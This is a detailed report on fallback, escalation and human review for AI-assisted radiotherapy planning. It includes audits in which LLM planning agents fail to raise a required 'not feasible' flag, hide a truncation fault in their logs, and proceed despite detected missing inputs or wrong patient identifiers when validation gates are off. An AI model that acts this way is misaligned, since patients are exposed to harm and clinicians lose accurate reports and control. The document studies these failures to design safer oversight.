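| Howard and colleagues | 10, throat | About 40 minutes to generate and navigate | Mean dose 2.0 to 3.4 Gy lower in swallowing muscles, but less even in targets |
| Huang and colleagues | 41, prostate or whole pelvis | 10 or 27 minutes to generate, then a median of 10 to refine | Physicians approved the refined plans for treatment |
| Chen and colleagues | 25, cervical brachytherapy | About 17 minutes, against a usual 30 to 60 | Better than manual plans in 65% of cases |
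| Dickhoff and colleagues | 10, cervical brachytherapy | Not compared here | Blinded reviewers preferred the new plan for 8 patients |

Howard and colleagues' study is the most relevant to a recovery pathway because it excluded patients whose original plans already met the goals for the swallowing muscles. Navigation raised the number of plans meeting the goal for the upper muscles from six to eight out of ten, and for the lower muscles from one to three, so seven still missed the second goal. Three plans also fell slightly below the coverage goal for the low-dose target, and no oncologist reviewed whether the compromises were acceptable.

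### Errors that every alternative shares

Alternative plans can settle a conflict between goals, but if a contour is wrong, every plan based on it will have the same error. For example, if the AI has wrongly extended the target into the parotid gland, covering the target and sparing the gland will seem to conflict more than they do. A physician might then give up coverage of the real tumour to protect the gland, when correcting the contour would have allowed both goals.

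The alternative plans also use the same density map, so agreement between them doesn't show that the dose is correct. Staff should confirm the contours and densities before comparing the plans.

Risk models can add errors. In the data that Schubert and colleagues used, current smokers appeared to tolerate higher lung doses, and the model predicted that a higher dose would lower their risk. The team excluded smokers because the software would have recommended giving their lungs more radiation. A clinician who looked only at a range of plans for a smoker would have seen lower predicted risks and might not have noticed why.

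Software can include some uncertainty in the trade-off. *Including robustness in multi-criteria optimization for intensity-modulated proton therapy* (2011) treats robustness, meaning how well a plan withstands errors, as another goal alongside target coverage and organ sparing. This helps with errors that the planner has modelled, such as a small shift in the patient's position, but it can't detect a target drawn in the wrong place.

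The machine setup can also limit every alternative. In the Maryland pilot, the only prostate plan that needed complete replanning was for a patient with a hip implant. The implant required partial arcs, but the tool always used two full arcs, and moving the sliders would not have changed that.

### How many plans to show

Reviewing each plan takes time, so offering more plans isn't always better. When clinics used BRIGHT for prostate brachytherapy from 2020 to 2024, staff selected three to five plans from the full set before inspecting their dose distributions. The new interface shows the whole set as points on a graph and lets users mark favourites and compare two at a time. Plans that meet every official goal appear in one corner, so users can see immediately if the software has found none.

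Chen and colleagues display only a few plans to avoid overwhelming the clinician. Because the clinician's ranking of the goals isn't known in advance, their software looks for a few plans that would serve any ranking well. For each possible ranking, it measures how far the best plan in a small set falls short of the best in the full set. It then chooses the small set whose largest shortfall is smallest. Showing only A and C, for example, would leave out the compromise a physician might want from B.

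Three to five plans seem enough for a recovery pathway. One should protect the target, another the organ in conflict, and at least one should lie between them. The scheduled plan can be another option if it passes its own checks. Two plans that differ by less than the likely conversion error should count as one.

### Who may choose

Planners and physicians make different compromises. Howard and colleagues cite two studies in which oncologists were more willing than planners or physicists to accept lower target coverage to spare the rectum. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) let physicians navigate plans for 10 prostate and 12 brain tumour patients they had previously treated. The physicians' prostate plans also protected the rectum and bladder more and covered the target's outer margin less.

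Physicians needed an average of 10 minutes for a prostate case and 16 for a brain tumour. Two weeks later, they compared their plans with the original clinical ones without knowing which were theirs. They preferred the clinical plan for six prostate patients and their own for two. For the brain tumours, they preferred the clinical plan in six cases and their own in three. A second physician compared the same prostate plans and preferred the navigated plan for five patients and the clinical plan for three. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they suggest that a plan chosen with sliders can seem better or worse on another day or to another physician.

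*A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports appreciable variation between physicians and that those with little navigation experience find the decision demanding. A covering physician may therefore need help from a planner who knows the system.

A planner can prepare the set of plans, remove dominated ones and, if all of them meet every hard goal, recommend one. The radiation oncologist should choose if any option breaks a hard goal or gives up target coverage to protect an organ. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (Jafar and Jia, 2025) also leaves final approval and resolving conflicts to the physician, even when AI handles the planning. The record should include the rejected options and a short reason for the choice, so that a colleague at the next session can follow the same priorities.

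### Whether to mark a default

BRIGHT opens on the most balanced plan. It scores each plan by its worse result against the goals, on coverage or sparing, and picks the plan with the highest score. With goals of 95% coverage and 22 Gy to the parotid, A exceeds the coverage goal by 3 percentage points but misses the parotid goal by 8 Gy, so it scores −8. B scores −2 and C scores −5, so the screen would open on B.

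This calculation treats one percentage point of coverage as equal to one gray. If each gray counted three times as much, B would score −6 and C would still score −5, so C would open first. Calling a plan "balanced" therefore involves an unstated judgement about how much the parotid matters.

A balanced default works reasonably well for routine planning. The Maryland tool always gives its objectives equal emphasis, and dosimetrists (the staff who make the plans) rated 82.5% of its early test plans acceptable. A balanced default is harder to justify when the goals conflict, because the physician may have good reason to favour one of them. If every option breaks a hard goal, the screen should mark none of them as recommended and require the physician to select one. If the software does mark a default, it should display the rule used to choose it.

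### Whether there is time during an online session

An online adaptive session is rarely long enough to generate a full plan database. *An improved hyperboxing algorithm for calculating a Pareto front representation* (2020) describes a head and neck case with six objectives and 144 plans. Each plan took about a minute to optimise, so running them one after another would take nearly two and a half hours. Even Howard and colleagues' 40 minutes would exceed the 15 to 30 minutes usually available for the adaptive steps.

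The median times recorded in Amsterdam for contouring, planning and plan review add up to about 18 minutes. That leaves about 12 minutes of the longest window, and the prostate physicians in Müller and colleagues' study needed 10 minutes for navigation alone.

A clinic can instead prepare two ranked lists of goals before the course begins, one favouring the target and the other favouring the organ most likely to conflict with it. At the session, the software would optimise one adapted plan for each list, and staff would compare these with the scheduled plan. On the Ethos, where staff can't change the goals during a session, the second list would probably need its own approved reference plan. Switching between the two reference plans would add time and give staff another chance to load the wrong one.

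A simpler option is to rely on the concessions the physician approved with the reference plan. For example, if the bowel enters the target's margin, staff may accept coverage down to 90% but may not exceed the bowel limit. The team then needs to make only one adapted plan and check that it stays within the concession. If it doesn't, and the physician can't choose another option in time, staff move to the pathway's next fallback. The planner can build a full set of alternatives before the next session.

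## Handing the case to a clinician

Most recovery pathways eventually need a person to make a decision. Escalation, which hands the case to that person, can go wrong in two ways: the system can carry on with a case that needed review (a missed escalation) or hand over one that didn't (a false escalation).

Nusrat and Thind conclude that, to escalate, a planning agent needs an action for stopping and requesting review, a rule for when to take it, and the information the rule depends on. Their evidence includes the planning logs of SAGE, their own hospital's agent.

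### The SAGE planning logs

The logs cover 39 runs for 31 radiosurgery patients, planned between July and September 2026. Each patient was to receive 21 Gy to a small target in the brain in one session. In each attempt, the language model received the current values of five dose goals and the results of up to three earlier attempts. It listed the failing goals and proposed new weights, and the planning system calculated a new dose. A run ended when all five goals were met or after ten attempts.

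Thirty-five runs met every goal, 28 of them after a single dose calculation. The other four used all ten attempts, and one goal failed every time.

| Run | Failing goal | Required | Values during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 27, first | Normal brain receiving 12 Gy | Below 10 cm³ | 11.56–12.27 cm³ |
| Patient 27, second | Target coverage | Above 95% | 74.70–82.35% |
| Patient 30, first | Maximum target dose | Below 26.5 Gy | 27.49–28.24 Gy |
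| Patient 30, second | Maximum target dose | Below 26.5 Gy | 26.90–28.11 Gy |

In all 88 of its replies, the agent listed exactly the goals that had failed in the figures it was given. But its instructions gave it no way to stop or ask for review, so it could only try again. Patient 27's two runs suggest that sparing the brain conflicted with covering the target, which a physician would have wanted to know after the first few attempts.

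In Patient 30's second run, a rule required the agent to write the flag "not feasible with priorities" if the maximum dose still failed after four attempts. The dose failed in all ten attempts, but the agent never wrote the flag. It never received the attempt number and saw at most the three latest attempts. In attempt 7, it considered the rule in its reasoning, counted three attempts and put off the flag.

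The agent did write a different flag, "no control", which applied when no optimisation objective could influence a failing goal. It could check this from its list of objectives. The flag appeared once, in the last attempt of Patient 27's first run, after a technical fault. In attempt 9, the agent had shortened its list of seven objectives with an ellipsis, and only the first objective reached the planning system. Attempts 9 and 10 produced no new dose, and the log repeated the values from attempt 8, so the final values alone did not reveal the fault.

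In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (2025), an earlier study of SAGE, a human reviewer either accepted each plan or sent it back for refinement, so the reviewer could still catch an unmet goal at the end. By then, though, the agent may have made many attempts at a goal it couldn't meet. The prostate version of SAGE always ran ten iterations, which took a median of 45 minutes in its most complex form. Nusrat, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Local large language model‐guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning* that the software rejected invalid replies but didn't systematically log how often. A rule for stopping a malfunctioning agent would need that count.

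The audit covers one agent at one hospital. It also can't show whether the four failed requests were impossible, because clinical cases have no known right answer.

### Writing the rule

The planning software should count how often the same goal fails and stop the run itself, since this needs no judgement from a language model. Based on the logs, the limit could start at four failures. No successful run needed more than four dose calculations, so this limit would have interrupted none of them. It would have ended all four unresolved runs early and avoided 22 of the 83 dose calculations.

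Stopping after three failures would have ended one run that went on to succeed. Patient 4's target coverage rose from 22% to 61%, then 88%, and passed at 97% on the fourth calculation. A better rule would therefore let a run continue past three failures while the failing goal is clearly improving.

The rule should count new dose calculations, because nine attempts in the successful runs failed while copying the plan and never produced a dose. Two attempts in a row without a new dose should trigger a separate escalation for a software fault. The limit of four comes from the same 39 runs that support it, so a clinic should test it on its own logs before relying on it.

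The escalation rule also shouldn't require proof. The full agent in OpenGray could escalate but missed most overlap conflicts, perhaps partly because its instructions required proof first. If a case is still unresolved after four calculations, that should be enough reason to call a clinician.

### Whom to call and what to tell them

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* that current adaptive systems require qualified clinicians to approve the AI's contours, and both a physician and a medical physicist to approve each new plan. Calling everyone about every problem would waste time, so the type of fault should determine who is called first. The waiting times below are suggestions for a clinic to adjust.

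| First call | Problem | Wait in ordinary planning | Wait with a patient on the couch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A hard goal keeps failing and nobody has shown a conflict | Half a day | 2 minutes, then the physician |
| Medical physicist | No new dose, a failed transfer, a wrong density map or a machine limit | 2 hours | 2 minutes, then the on-call physicist |
| Radiation oncologist | A doubtful target, contradictory instructions or a hard goal that must be relaxed | One working day | 2 minutes, then the deputy |

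A lack of response should never count as approval. In ordinary planning, the case stays unapproved and moves to a deputy when the response time runs out. If the patient is on the treatment couch, the beam stays off unless a physician has approved a plan for that session or agreed beforehand to the conditions for using the scheduled plan.

The message should let its reader act without reopening the whole case. For Patient 27's first run, it might contain:

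| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Planner: improve the optimisation, or pass the case to the physician |
| What failed | Normal brain receiving 12 Gy is 11.7 cm³; the limit is 10 cm³ |
| What the agent tried | Eight dose calculations, all between 11.56 and 12.27 cm³ |
| Status | Unresolved; no proof that the goals conflict |
| Faults | The last two attempts produced no dose |
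| Physician's priorities | Which goal to protect first, and any concession already agreed |
| Deadline | Time of the next call, and who will receive it |

The prescribing physician's priorities matter most when a covering physician reviews the case. At Fox Chase, covering physicians chose adapted plans less often than prescribing physicians did. A short note on why the prescriber wanted to adapt might have changed some of those choices.

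Adding a recommendation is riskier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians improved their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice more often (77% of the time, up from 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, down from 92%). A persuasive justification for a proposed compromise could have the same effect in treatment planning.

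One remedy is to control when the recommendation appears. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a system by Ma and colleagues that estimates whether the human or the AI is more likely to be right about a case. If the human is judged more likely to be right, the system withholds the AI's recommendation or shows it only after the human has made an independent judgement. For an escalated plan, the software could show the failed goals and the dose first, and its preferred compromise only after the physician has entered a choice.

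### An example with the patient on the couch

Suppose a man with bladder cancer is on the treatment couch. Fifteen minutes after the first scan, the adapted plan exceeds a hard dose limit for the bowel, and the scheduled plan misses part of the bladder. The contours are correct. Only the radiation oncologist can decide which compromise to accept, and the oncologist is with another patient.

Meanwhile, the bladder is filling. Khouya, Pöttgen and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation Time as a Determinant of the Dosimetric Effectiveness*, studied nine patients with scans taken before and after adaptation. In half of the treatment series, the margin needed to cover the target depended significantly on time. Staff can estimate how long they can wait:

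W = m / v − t − r

The time available to reach a physician and get a decision is how long the plan will fit, minus the time since the first scan and the time the remaining steps will take after the decision. The plan fits until the bladder wall leaves the margin. If the wall can move 5 mm and moves 0.2 mm a minute, the plan fits for 25 minutes after the first scan. If 15 minutes have passed, and the dose check, second scan and beam delivery will take about five more, about five minutes remain to reach a physician and get a decision.

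At 0.25 mm a minute there is no time left to wait, while at 0.1 mm a minute there are 30 minutes. These speeds are invented for the example. A clinic can measure its own from pairs of scans, and should base its limit on patients whose bladders fill quickly.

With five minutes available, the call could go like this:

1. At minute 15, the lead therapist calls the radiation oncologist, and the screen starts a countdown to minute 20.
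2. At minute 17, nobody has answered, so the therapist calls the deputy.
3. At minute 20, there is still no decision, so the adapted plan expires. The scheduled plan doesn't cover the bladder, so the beam stays off and the patient gets up.
4. Staff start again with an emptier bladder once a physician is available, or postpone the session.

If the oncologist calls back at minute 24 and accepts the adapted plan, staff need a new scan before they can act on the approval, because the patient's anatomy has changed since the last one.

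The effect of waiting varies by disease site. Pöttgen, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Fractionation versus Adaptation for Compensation of Target Volume Changes*, found that changes during the session reduced the benefit of adapting for bladder cancer, even with margins of 5 to 10 mm. In cervical cancer, *Quantifying the dosimetric impact of online daily adaptation for MR-guided RT* reports mean reductions in target dose of only 0.08% to 2.20% over 49 to 57 minutes. A single department-wide waiting limit would therefore be too long for some patients and needlessly short for others.

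The time needed also depends on the physician. In *A cone-beam computed tomography based workflow for online adaptive ultra-hypofractionated radiotherapy*, adaptation for prostate cancer took a median of 24 minutes, but 19 with the fastest physician and 33 with the slowest, who handled only two sessions. The countdown should therefore run from the actual time of the first scan.

### Rules that learn when to defer

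An uncertainty threshold sends a case to a clinician when the AI is likely to be wrong. Learned deferral also depends on whether the clinician is likely to do better. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces learned deferral to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 presented it as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of humans and AI. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag formalised it as learning to predict and to defer together.

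With known error rates, a simple version of the rule is to defer when

P(AI wrong) > P(clinician wrong) + c

where c is the cost of a review, expressed as a probability of error that would be equally bad. Suppose c is 5%. If the AI has a 20% chance of misplacing an organ's edge and a clinician has an 8% chance, the system defers. If the scan is so blurred that the clinician's chance of error is 18%, it doesn't, because a review would gain 2 points and cost 5. An uncertainty threshold would treat the two cases alike. In radiotherapy, the blurred case might be a reason to take another scan.

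Real error rates have to come from cases that both the AI and clinicians have read. In two-stage deferral, the AI model stays fixed and a separate model, called the rejector, learns whether the AI or a clinician should handle each case. This suits hospitals, which often can't retrain a commercial product.

Researchers have usually tested these methods on simulated clinicians. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real readings of 324 chest X-rays, pooled from up to ten radiologists. They compared classic deferral with a version that adds a third option, sending the case to a radiologist along with the AI's suggestion.

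| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Classic deferral | Deferral with optional guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR (real readings) | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert (partly simulated) | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR (partly simulated) | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Classic deferral outperformed the alternatives on the partly simulated datasets but not on the one that used only real readings. Deferral with guidance did better on every dataset, and it deferred 38% of cases on the one with only real readings.

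A simpler method may achieve that gain. On the real readings, a rejector that received only the name of the finding, such as fracture or fluid around the lung, also reached 97.5%. It must have made the same choice for every patient with a given question, so it had learned only which reader was best at each finding. A clinic could write such a rule as a table, for example assigning every swallowing muscle to one reviewer and every bladder to the AI plus a quick check.

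The study also relied on readings made in advance, so it assumed that a radiologist would read a case the same way after being told that the AI had passed it on.

### When the AI says nothing

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. Each treated nine simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real cases. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination. After three cases without AI, one group saw every AI prediction, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the system hid some predictions, most of them wrong, and displayed "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions for which the system would hide its prediction. About 11% of those predictions were correct.

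| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the rise in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before were barely affected (2 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others), though the study wasn't designed to compare these groups. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could also have influenced the results.

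A handover message should label anything the model didn't assess instead of leaving it blank. If a contouring model outlines the prostate but leaves the lymph nodes for the physician to outline, the screen should list the nodes as "not assessed" and require an entry before anyone can approve the plan. Otherwise, a tired physician might read the missing outline as a decision not to treat the nodes.

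### How well clinicians catch AI errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Guberina and colleagues measured it in Essen, where 13 physicians corrected outlines of bladder targets that three algorithms had carried over from an earlier scan. The physicians didn't know which algorithm had produced each outline. The study focused on parts of the outline where two of the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm.

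On average, physicians left about 70% of an algorithm's error after correction, so a 10 mm error would become 7 mm. The best physician left 43%, and one made essentially no net correction. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience did somewhat better than those with less.

Adding reviewers may not solve this. When the team combined the physicians' corrections into a consensus outline, 62% of the error remained, not significantly better than the average physician's result. The physicians had all started from the same wrong outline. The study used one hospital and deliberately difficult parts of the target, so less error would probably remain in ordinary contours. Clinics still have reason to allow for uncorrected contour errors when they set margins.

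Estimates of automation bias from other specialties look contradictory. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias in about 7% of cases. In the randomised trial *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer made only 0.2% of AI-assisted readings less accurate.

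Much of the gap comes from how often the AI was wrong. The mammography experiment used wrong suggestions in 12 of its last 40 cases, while the AI in the lung trial was wrong in 2.3% of readings. The 12 harmful adoptions in the lung trial were 0.2% of all readings but 10% of the AI's 120 wrong answers, which is a much less reassuring rate for a patient whose plan contains an error.

*Stuck on Suggestions* found that automation bias was no more frequent under time pressure, but it may have had too few cases to detect a difference. The errors also seemed more severe under time pressure. This matters for adaptive sessions because reviewers are always short of time.

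### Showing uncertainty, and asking too often

*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists displaying the AI's uncertainty as one possible way to reduce automation bias. There is little evidence from radiotherapy on whether this works. In *Intricacies of Human-AI Interaction in Dynamic Decision-Making for Precision Oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues asked 13 physicians and residents to choose a dose for the rest of a patient's treatment, then showed them an AI recommendation with its uncertainty. The participants changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer, generally towards the AI's recommendation.

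Every participant saw the uncertainty, so the study can't show what difference it made. The study also had no correct answers to judge the changes against. For now, a sensible use of uncertainty is to direct attention to a particular region or goal, instead of giving the whole plan a single confidence score.

Training clinicians in AI literacy may not be enough either. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which biased or overconfident AI output made even trained clinicians less accurate.

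Alert fatigue creates the opposite problem. Some parents, for example, ignore repeated glucose alarms. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. In independent tests, the model missed many cases and raised so many false alarms that it caused severe alert fatigue. Its developers had trained it on curated historical data that relied on billing codes and didn't match the messy records of a working hospital.

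A planning system should interrupt staff only when they can do something about the problem. Court and colleagues are adding a warning that appears in their planning software when a user changes a margin from its default. The user can then fix a typing error in seconds. If the warning appeared at the final plan check, the physicist would have to find out whether the change was deliberate.

### Reviewing every plan or only selected ones

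The case for selective review is that serious AI errors are rare and clinicians have limited attention. In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom found extremely low rates of gross failure for the head and neck organs they tested. They suggest that experts may soon no longer need to inspect every contour, provided that quality checks in the workflow are accurate enough.

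That condition is hard to meet. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model kept the 25% of digestive-tract images about which it was most confident and deferred the rest. Its accuracy was 85% on the images it kept, compared with 68% on the full set, but it still missed 39% of the abnormal images it kept. If clinicians had reviewed only the deferred images, they would not have seen the ones it missed.

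To compare the options roughly, suppose 20 of 1,000 plans contain a serious error. A quick review takes 5 minutes and catches 60% of errors, while a thorough one takes 15 minutes and catches 90%. As in the earlier threshold example, the trigger flags 16 of the 20 flawed plans and 98 sound ones.

| Policy | Errors caught | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick review of every plan | 12 | 83 hours |
| Thorough review of flagged plans only | 14 | 29 hours |
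| Thorough review of flagged plans, quick review of the rest | 17 | 102 hours |

Selective review looks excellent here only because the trigger is good. If the trigger caught 8 of the 20 errors, selective review would find 7, while a quick review of every plan would still find 12. With these review rates, the trigger has to catch more than two-thirds of errors for selective review to find more than the quick review does. The combined policy depends less on the trigger and would find about 14 errors even with the weaker one, but staff may look less carefully at plans that the software hasn't flagged.

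Human review also works better for some errors than others. In the Houston study, four of five physicists caught the wrong prescription in the first set of plans, three of five caught both wrong prescriptions in the second, and nobody flagged a correct one. Margins were harder to check. Of the three physicists who checked them, two measured by hand and the third recreated them in different planning software, which can draw the same margin slightly differently. An uncertainty score wouldn't have helped either, because the AI had followed its instructions. Software that compares the margin with the directive would be a better check, and it can run on every plan.

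For now, a physician and a physicist should still approve every plan, but software can check prescriptions, margins and goals so that routine plans need only a short review and flagged plans get a thorough one. Zhu and colleagues would also require a physician's review for high-risk anatomy, a large overlap between the target and an organ, or low-confidence contours, which is a reasonable starting list.

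*ESR Essentials* suggests that reviewers may be starting to trust the AI too much, a form of automation bias, if their final contours agree more and more with the same AI model while editing time falls. Easier cases could produce the same pattern, so the clinic would need to recheck some of the contours. For targets where a mistake would do the most harm, the physician could draw a few slices before seeing the AI's outline, to have something to compare it with. Guberina and colleagues didn't test this approach.

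## Testing the fallbacks before clinical use

Reviewers can miss errors even when looking for them, so a clinic has to test its recovery pathway with the staff who will use it as well as with the software. The five tests below start with the easiest to run, which software can repeat hundreds of times, and end with the one closest to treating a patient.

| Test | What the clinic does | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
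|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Runs cases whose correct decision experts have already settled | Missed and false escalations | Problems that nobody thought to include |
| Deliberate faults | Removes an input, swaps an identifier, stops a service or plants an error for staff to find | Triggers that don't fire and fallbacks that don't start | How often such faults happen in practice |
| Replay | Reruns past sessions with one step changed or left out | Poor doses on real anatomy, and patients who don't suit the fallback | What staff would have done at the time |
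| Rehearsal | Has staff work through sessions in an emulator or on a phantom | Slow handovers, missing permissions and confusing screens | The effects of a real patient moving or becoming uncomfortable |
| Silent running | Runs the system beside normal care with its output hidden | Problems with the clinic's current patients and data | Whether staff would accept a wrong output |

If a later test leads to a change in the software or the procedure, the clinic should repeat the earlier ones.

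### What to measure

The clinic should report missed and false escalations as separate rates. Suppose a test set has 40 cases that need review and 160 that don't. If the system fails to escalate 4 of the 40 and escalates 8 of the 160, the missed escalation rate is 10% and the false escalation rate is 5%. Overall accuracy is much less informative, because a system that never escalated would be right in 80% of these cases.

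Staff judge a fallback plan by calculating its dose on the patient's anatomy that day, using contours that someone has checked without relying on the AI. They should record the worst results as well as the median.

Time to a safe state runs from when the fault occurs until staff either have an approved plan that fits the patient or have ended the session. For example, if a contour goes wrong at minute 6, staff notice at minute 13 and a physician approves a corrected plan at minute 21, the time is 15 minutes, including seven when nobody knew there was a problem. If nobody notices the fault, the test never reaches a safe state. The clinic should count such tests separately, because leaving them out of the average would make the pathway look faster than it is.

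When two faults coincide, the clinic should measure the harm by calculating how far the doses to the target and organs move from the intended doses, then compare this with the effect of each fault alone.

### Cases with a known answer

Most of the test cases come from the clinic's own list of failures. For contradictory dose goals, the clinic can copy OpenGray's method of building requests with a provable answer. Each case that needs review should be paired with a nearly identical one that doesn't, so that a system that escalates everything gets half of them wrong.

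Experts need to decide the correct answers to test requests before the system runs. Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *RadOnc-Agent* for a Mayo Clinic Arizona system released in October 2026. The system uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to choose among 26 functions that cover radiotherapy from the first treatment decision to follow-up. Two reviewers independently labelled the correct function for each test request, and a third settled disagreements. The team finalised the requests only after locking the software.

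In one test, the team removed a required input from 520 requests and ran each request three times. The correct response was to ask for the missing information or decline to proceed. The language model did so in 1,516 of 1,560 runs and tried to proceed in the other 44. It had detected the gap in at least 12 of those 44. A validation gate, a fixed software check on every call, blocked all 44. Testers should record what a system does after detecting a fault, because it may still try to proceed.

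### Deliberate faults in the software

Jiang and colleagues also disrupted 90 of 600 workflow runs on invented patients. They withheld an input in 45 runs and made a service fail temporarily in the other 45. RadOnc-Agent recovered in 84 of the 90 runs, and in 45 of 48 similarly disrupted runs on real patients' records.

In these recoveries, testers supplied the missing information or restored the service, and the agent then had to finish the workflow. The test shows that the agent can usually wait and resume, but not that it can find a safe alternative when a service stays down, which is the harder task for a radiotherapy fallback.

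The injected faults also differed from the agent's most common failures. The agent failed to complete 21 of the 600 workflows, nine because it didn't pass on an earlier result and six because it took steps in the wrong order. A clinic testing a similar agent should add both to the faults it injects.

In another test, which used simulated services, the team put the wrong patient, course or plan identifier into 360 calls. None of the calls went through when the validation gates were on. With the gates off, the language model rejected only 17, and the other 343 (95%) went through. This is a strong reason to leave identity checks to ordinary software. It also means the agent should stop if the gates are down.

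Fan, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested CT-PrepAgent with some faults that it should not try to repair. The system, released in August 2026, prepares CT scans for use by other software. One scan can contain several series of images, and a language model picks one from those that pass fixed checks. The team injected 60 faults of six types, including failed file conversions and missing labels. Half had a safe alternative, but the rest had none, so the system should quarantine those cases, which means setting them aside without producing an output.

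| Version | Repairable faults recovered | Other faults quarantined |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| May choose again | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| May choose again, then falls back on fixed expert rules | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

A clinic needs both halves of this test. The one-attempt version has a perfect quarantine score but can't recover any case, while a system that always produced an output might do well on the repairable half but be dangerous on the other.

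The developers injected the same kinds of fault that they had set up recovery routes for, and each run started from a scripted decision. The full version's perfect score therefore shows only that the routes work as designed. Fan and colleagues say that the test doesn't measure clinical safety or how often such faults occur.

### Two faults at once

Neither study reports a test of two different faults together, and Jiang and colleagues leave this for later work. The eight failures listed earlier make 28 possible pairs, and a clinic should begin with those in which one fault makes the fallback for the other unusable. For example, the software might produce no adapted plan on a day when the bladder is so full that the scheduled plan misses the target. The correct outcome is to leave the beam off. To measure the possible harm, staff can calculate the dose that the scheduled plan would have delivered.

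Such pairs can be more common than they seem. Two unrelated faults that each affect 1% of sessions coincide in 1 session in 10,000. But if the second fault occurs in 20% of the sessions that have the first, perhaps because bowel gas causes both, they coincide in 1 in 500.

### Why a completed workflow can still be wrong

In their main tests, Jiang and colleagues counted a workflow as complete if every required function returned output that the software could read, so a correctly formatted outline of the wrong organ would pass.

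One part of the study came closer to measuring a clinical result. A function compared each patient's planning scan with a later one and flagged patients who might need a new plan. The workflows containing this function finished in 172 of 180 runs. The function flagged 22 of the 24 patients whose plan later changed, and 3 of the 36 whose plan didn't. The completion rate doesn't reflect the two patients the function missed. This comparison also only measures agreement with the clinic's later decisions, which may not have been the best ones.

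CT-PrepAgent has the same limitation. On 60 real CT studies, it produced 42 outputs that passed its checks, compared with 37 for the expert rules alone. The extra five came from studies where the rules left a tie between series, and picking one of the tied series at random also added five. Nobody had labelled the series a clinician would have wanted, so the checks confirm properties such as geometry and spacing, but not that the right series was chosen.

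A clinic should score each test in two ways. Software can check whether the run ended in a permitted state. A clinician who hasn't seen the system's answer should then decide what the patient needed, and staff can compare that decision with the system's.

### Planted errors for staff to find

In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested the people who check information going into MD Anderson's automated planning system. Participants thought they were evaluating the system's usability, and nobody told them that the cases might contain errors.

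Four trainee radiation oncologists reviewed treatment requests, and two missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes. The trainees said the form packed too much into one list. The team reorganised it by side of the body, and five new trainees caught every error.

Four of five radiation therapists caught all three errors planted in the CT scans. The fifth named every error aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans. This therapist would have received a perfect score on a test that measured only whether people noticed the errors.

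The physicists did worst. In the final version of the test, none of them noticed that the team had deleted ten slices from a target contour, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Several said that contouring wasn't part of their job, and many had treated the approval step as something to click through so that planning could continue. Because this step couldn't be relied on to catch bad contours, the team decided to rely on the radiation oncologist's review instead.

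Checklists can help reviewers catch errors in automated plans. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, gave eight physicists ten automated plans each, five of which contained an error. The physicists caught 27 of the 40 errors. After a two-week break, they each used a 90-item checklist to review ten more plans, and caught 35 of 40. All eight used the checklist in the second round, so practice may explain part of the gain.

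The physicists also found the checklist too long, so the team cut it to 18 items and tested it with 14 trainee physicists, who were randomly assigned to review plans with or without it. Trainees caught 70% of errors with the checklist and 53% without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a trial this small could easily miss a real benefit.

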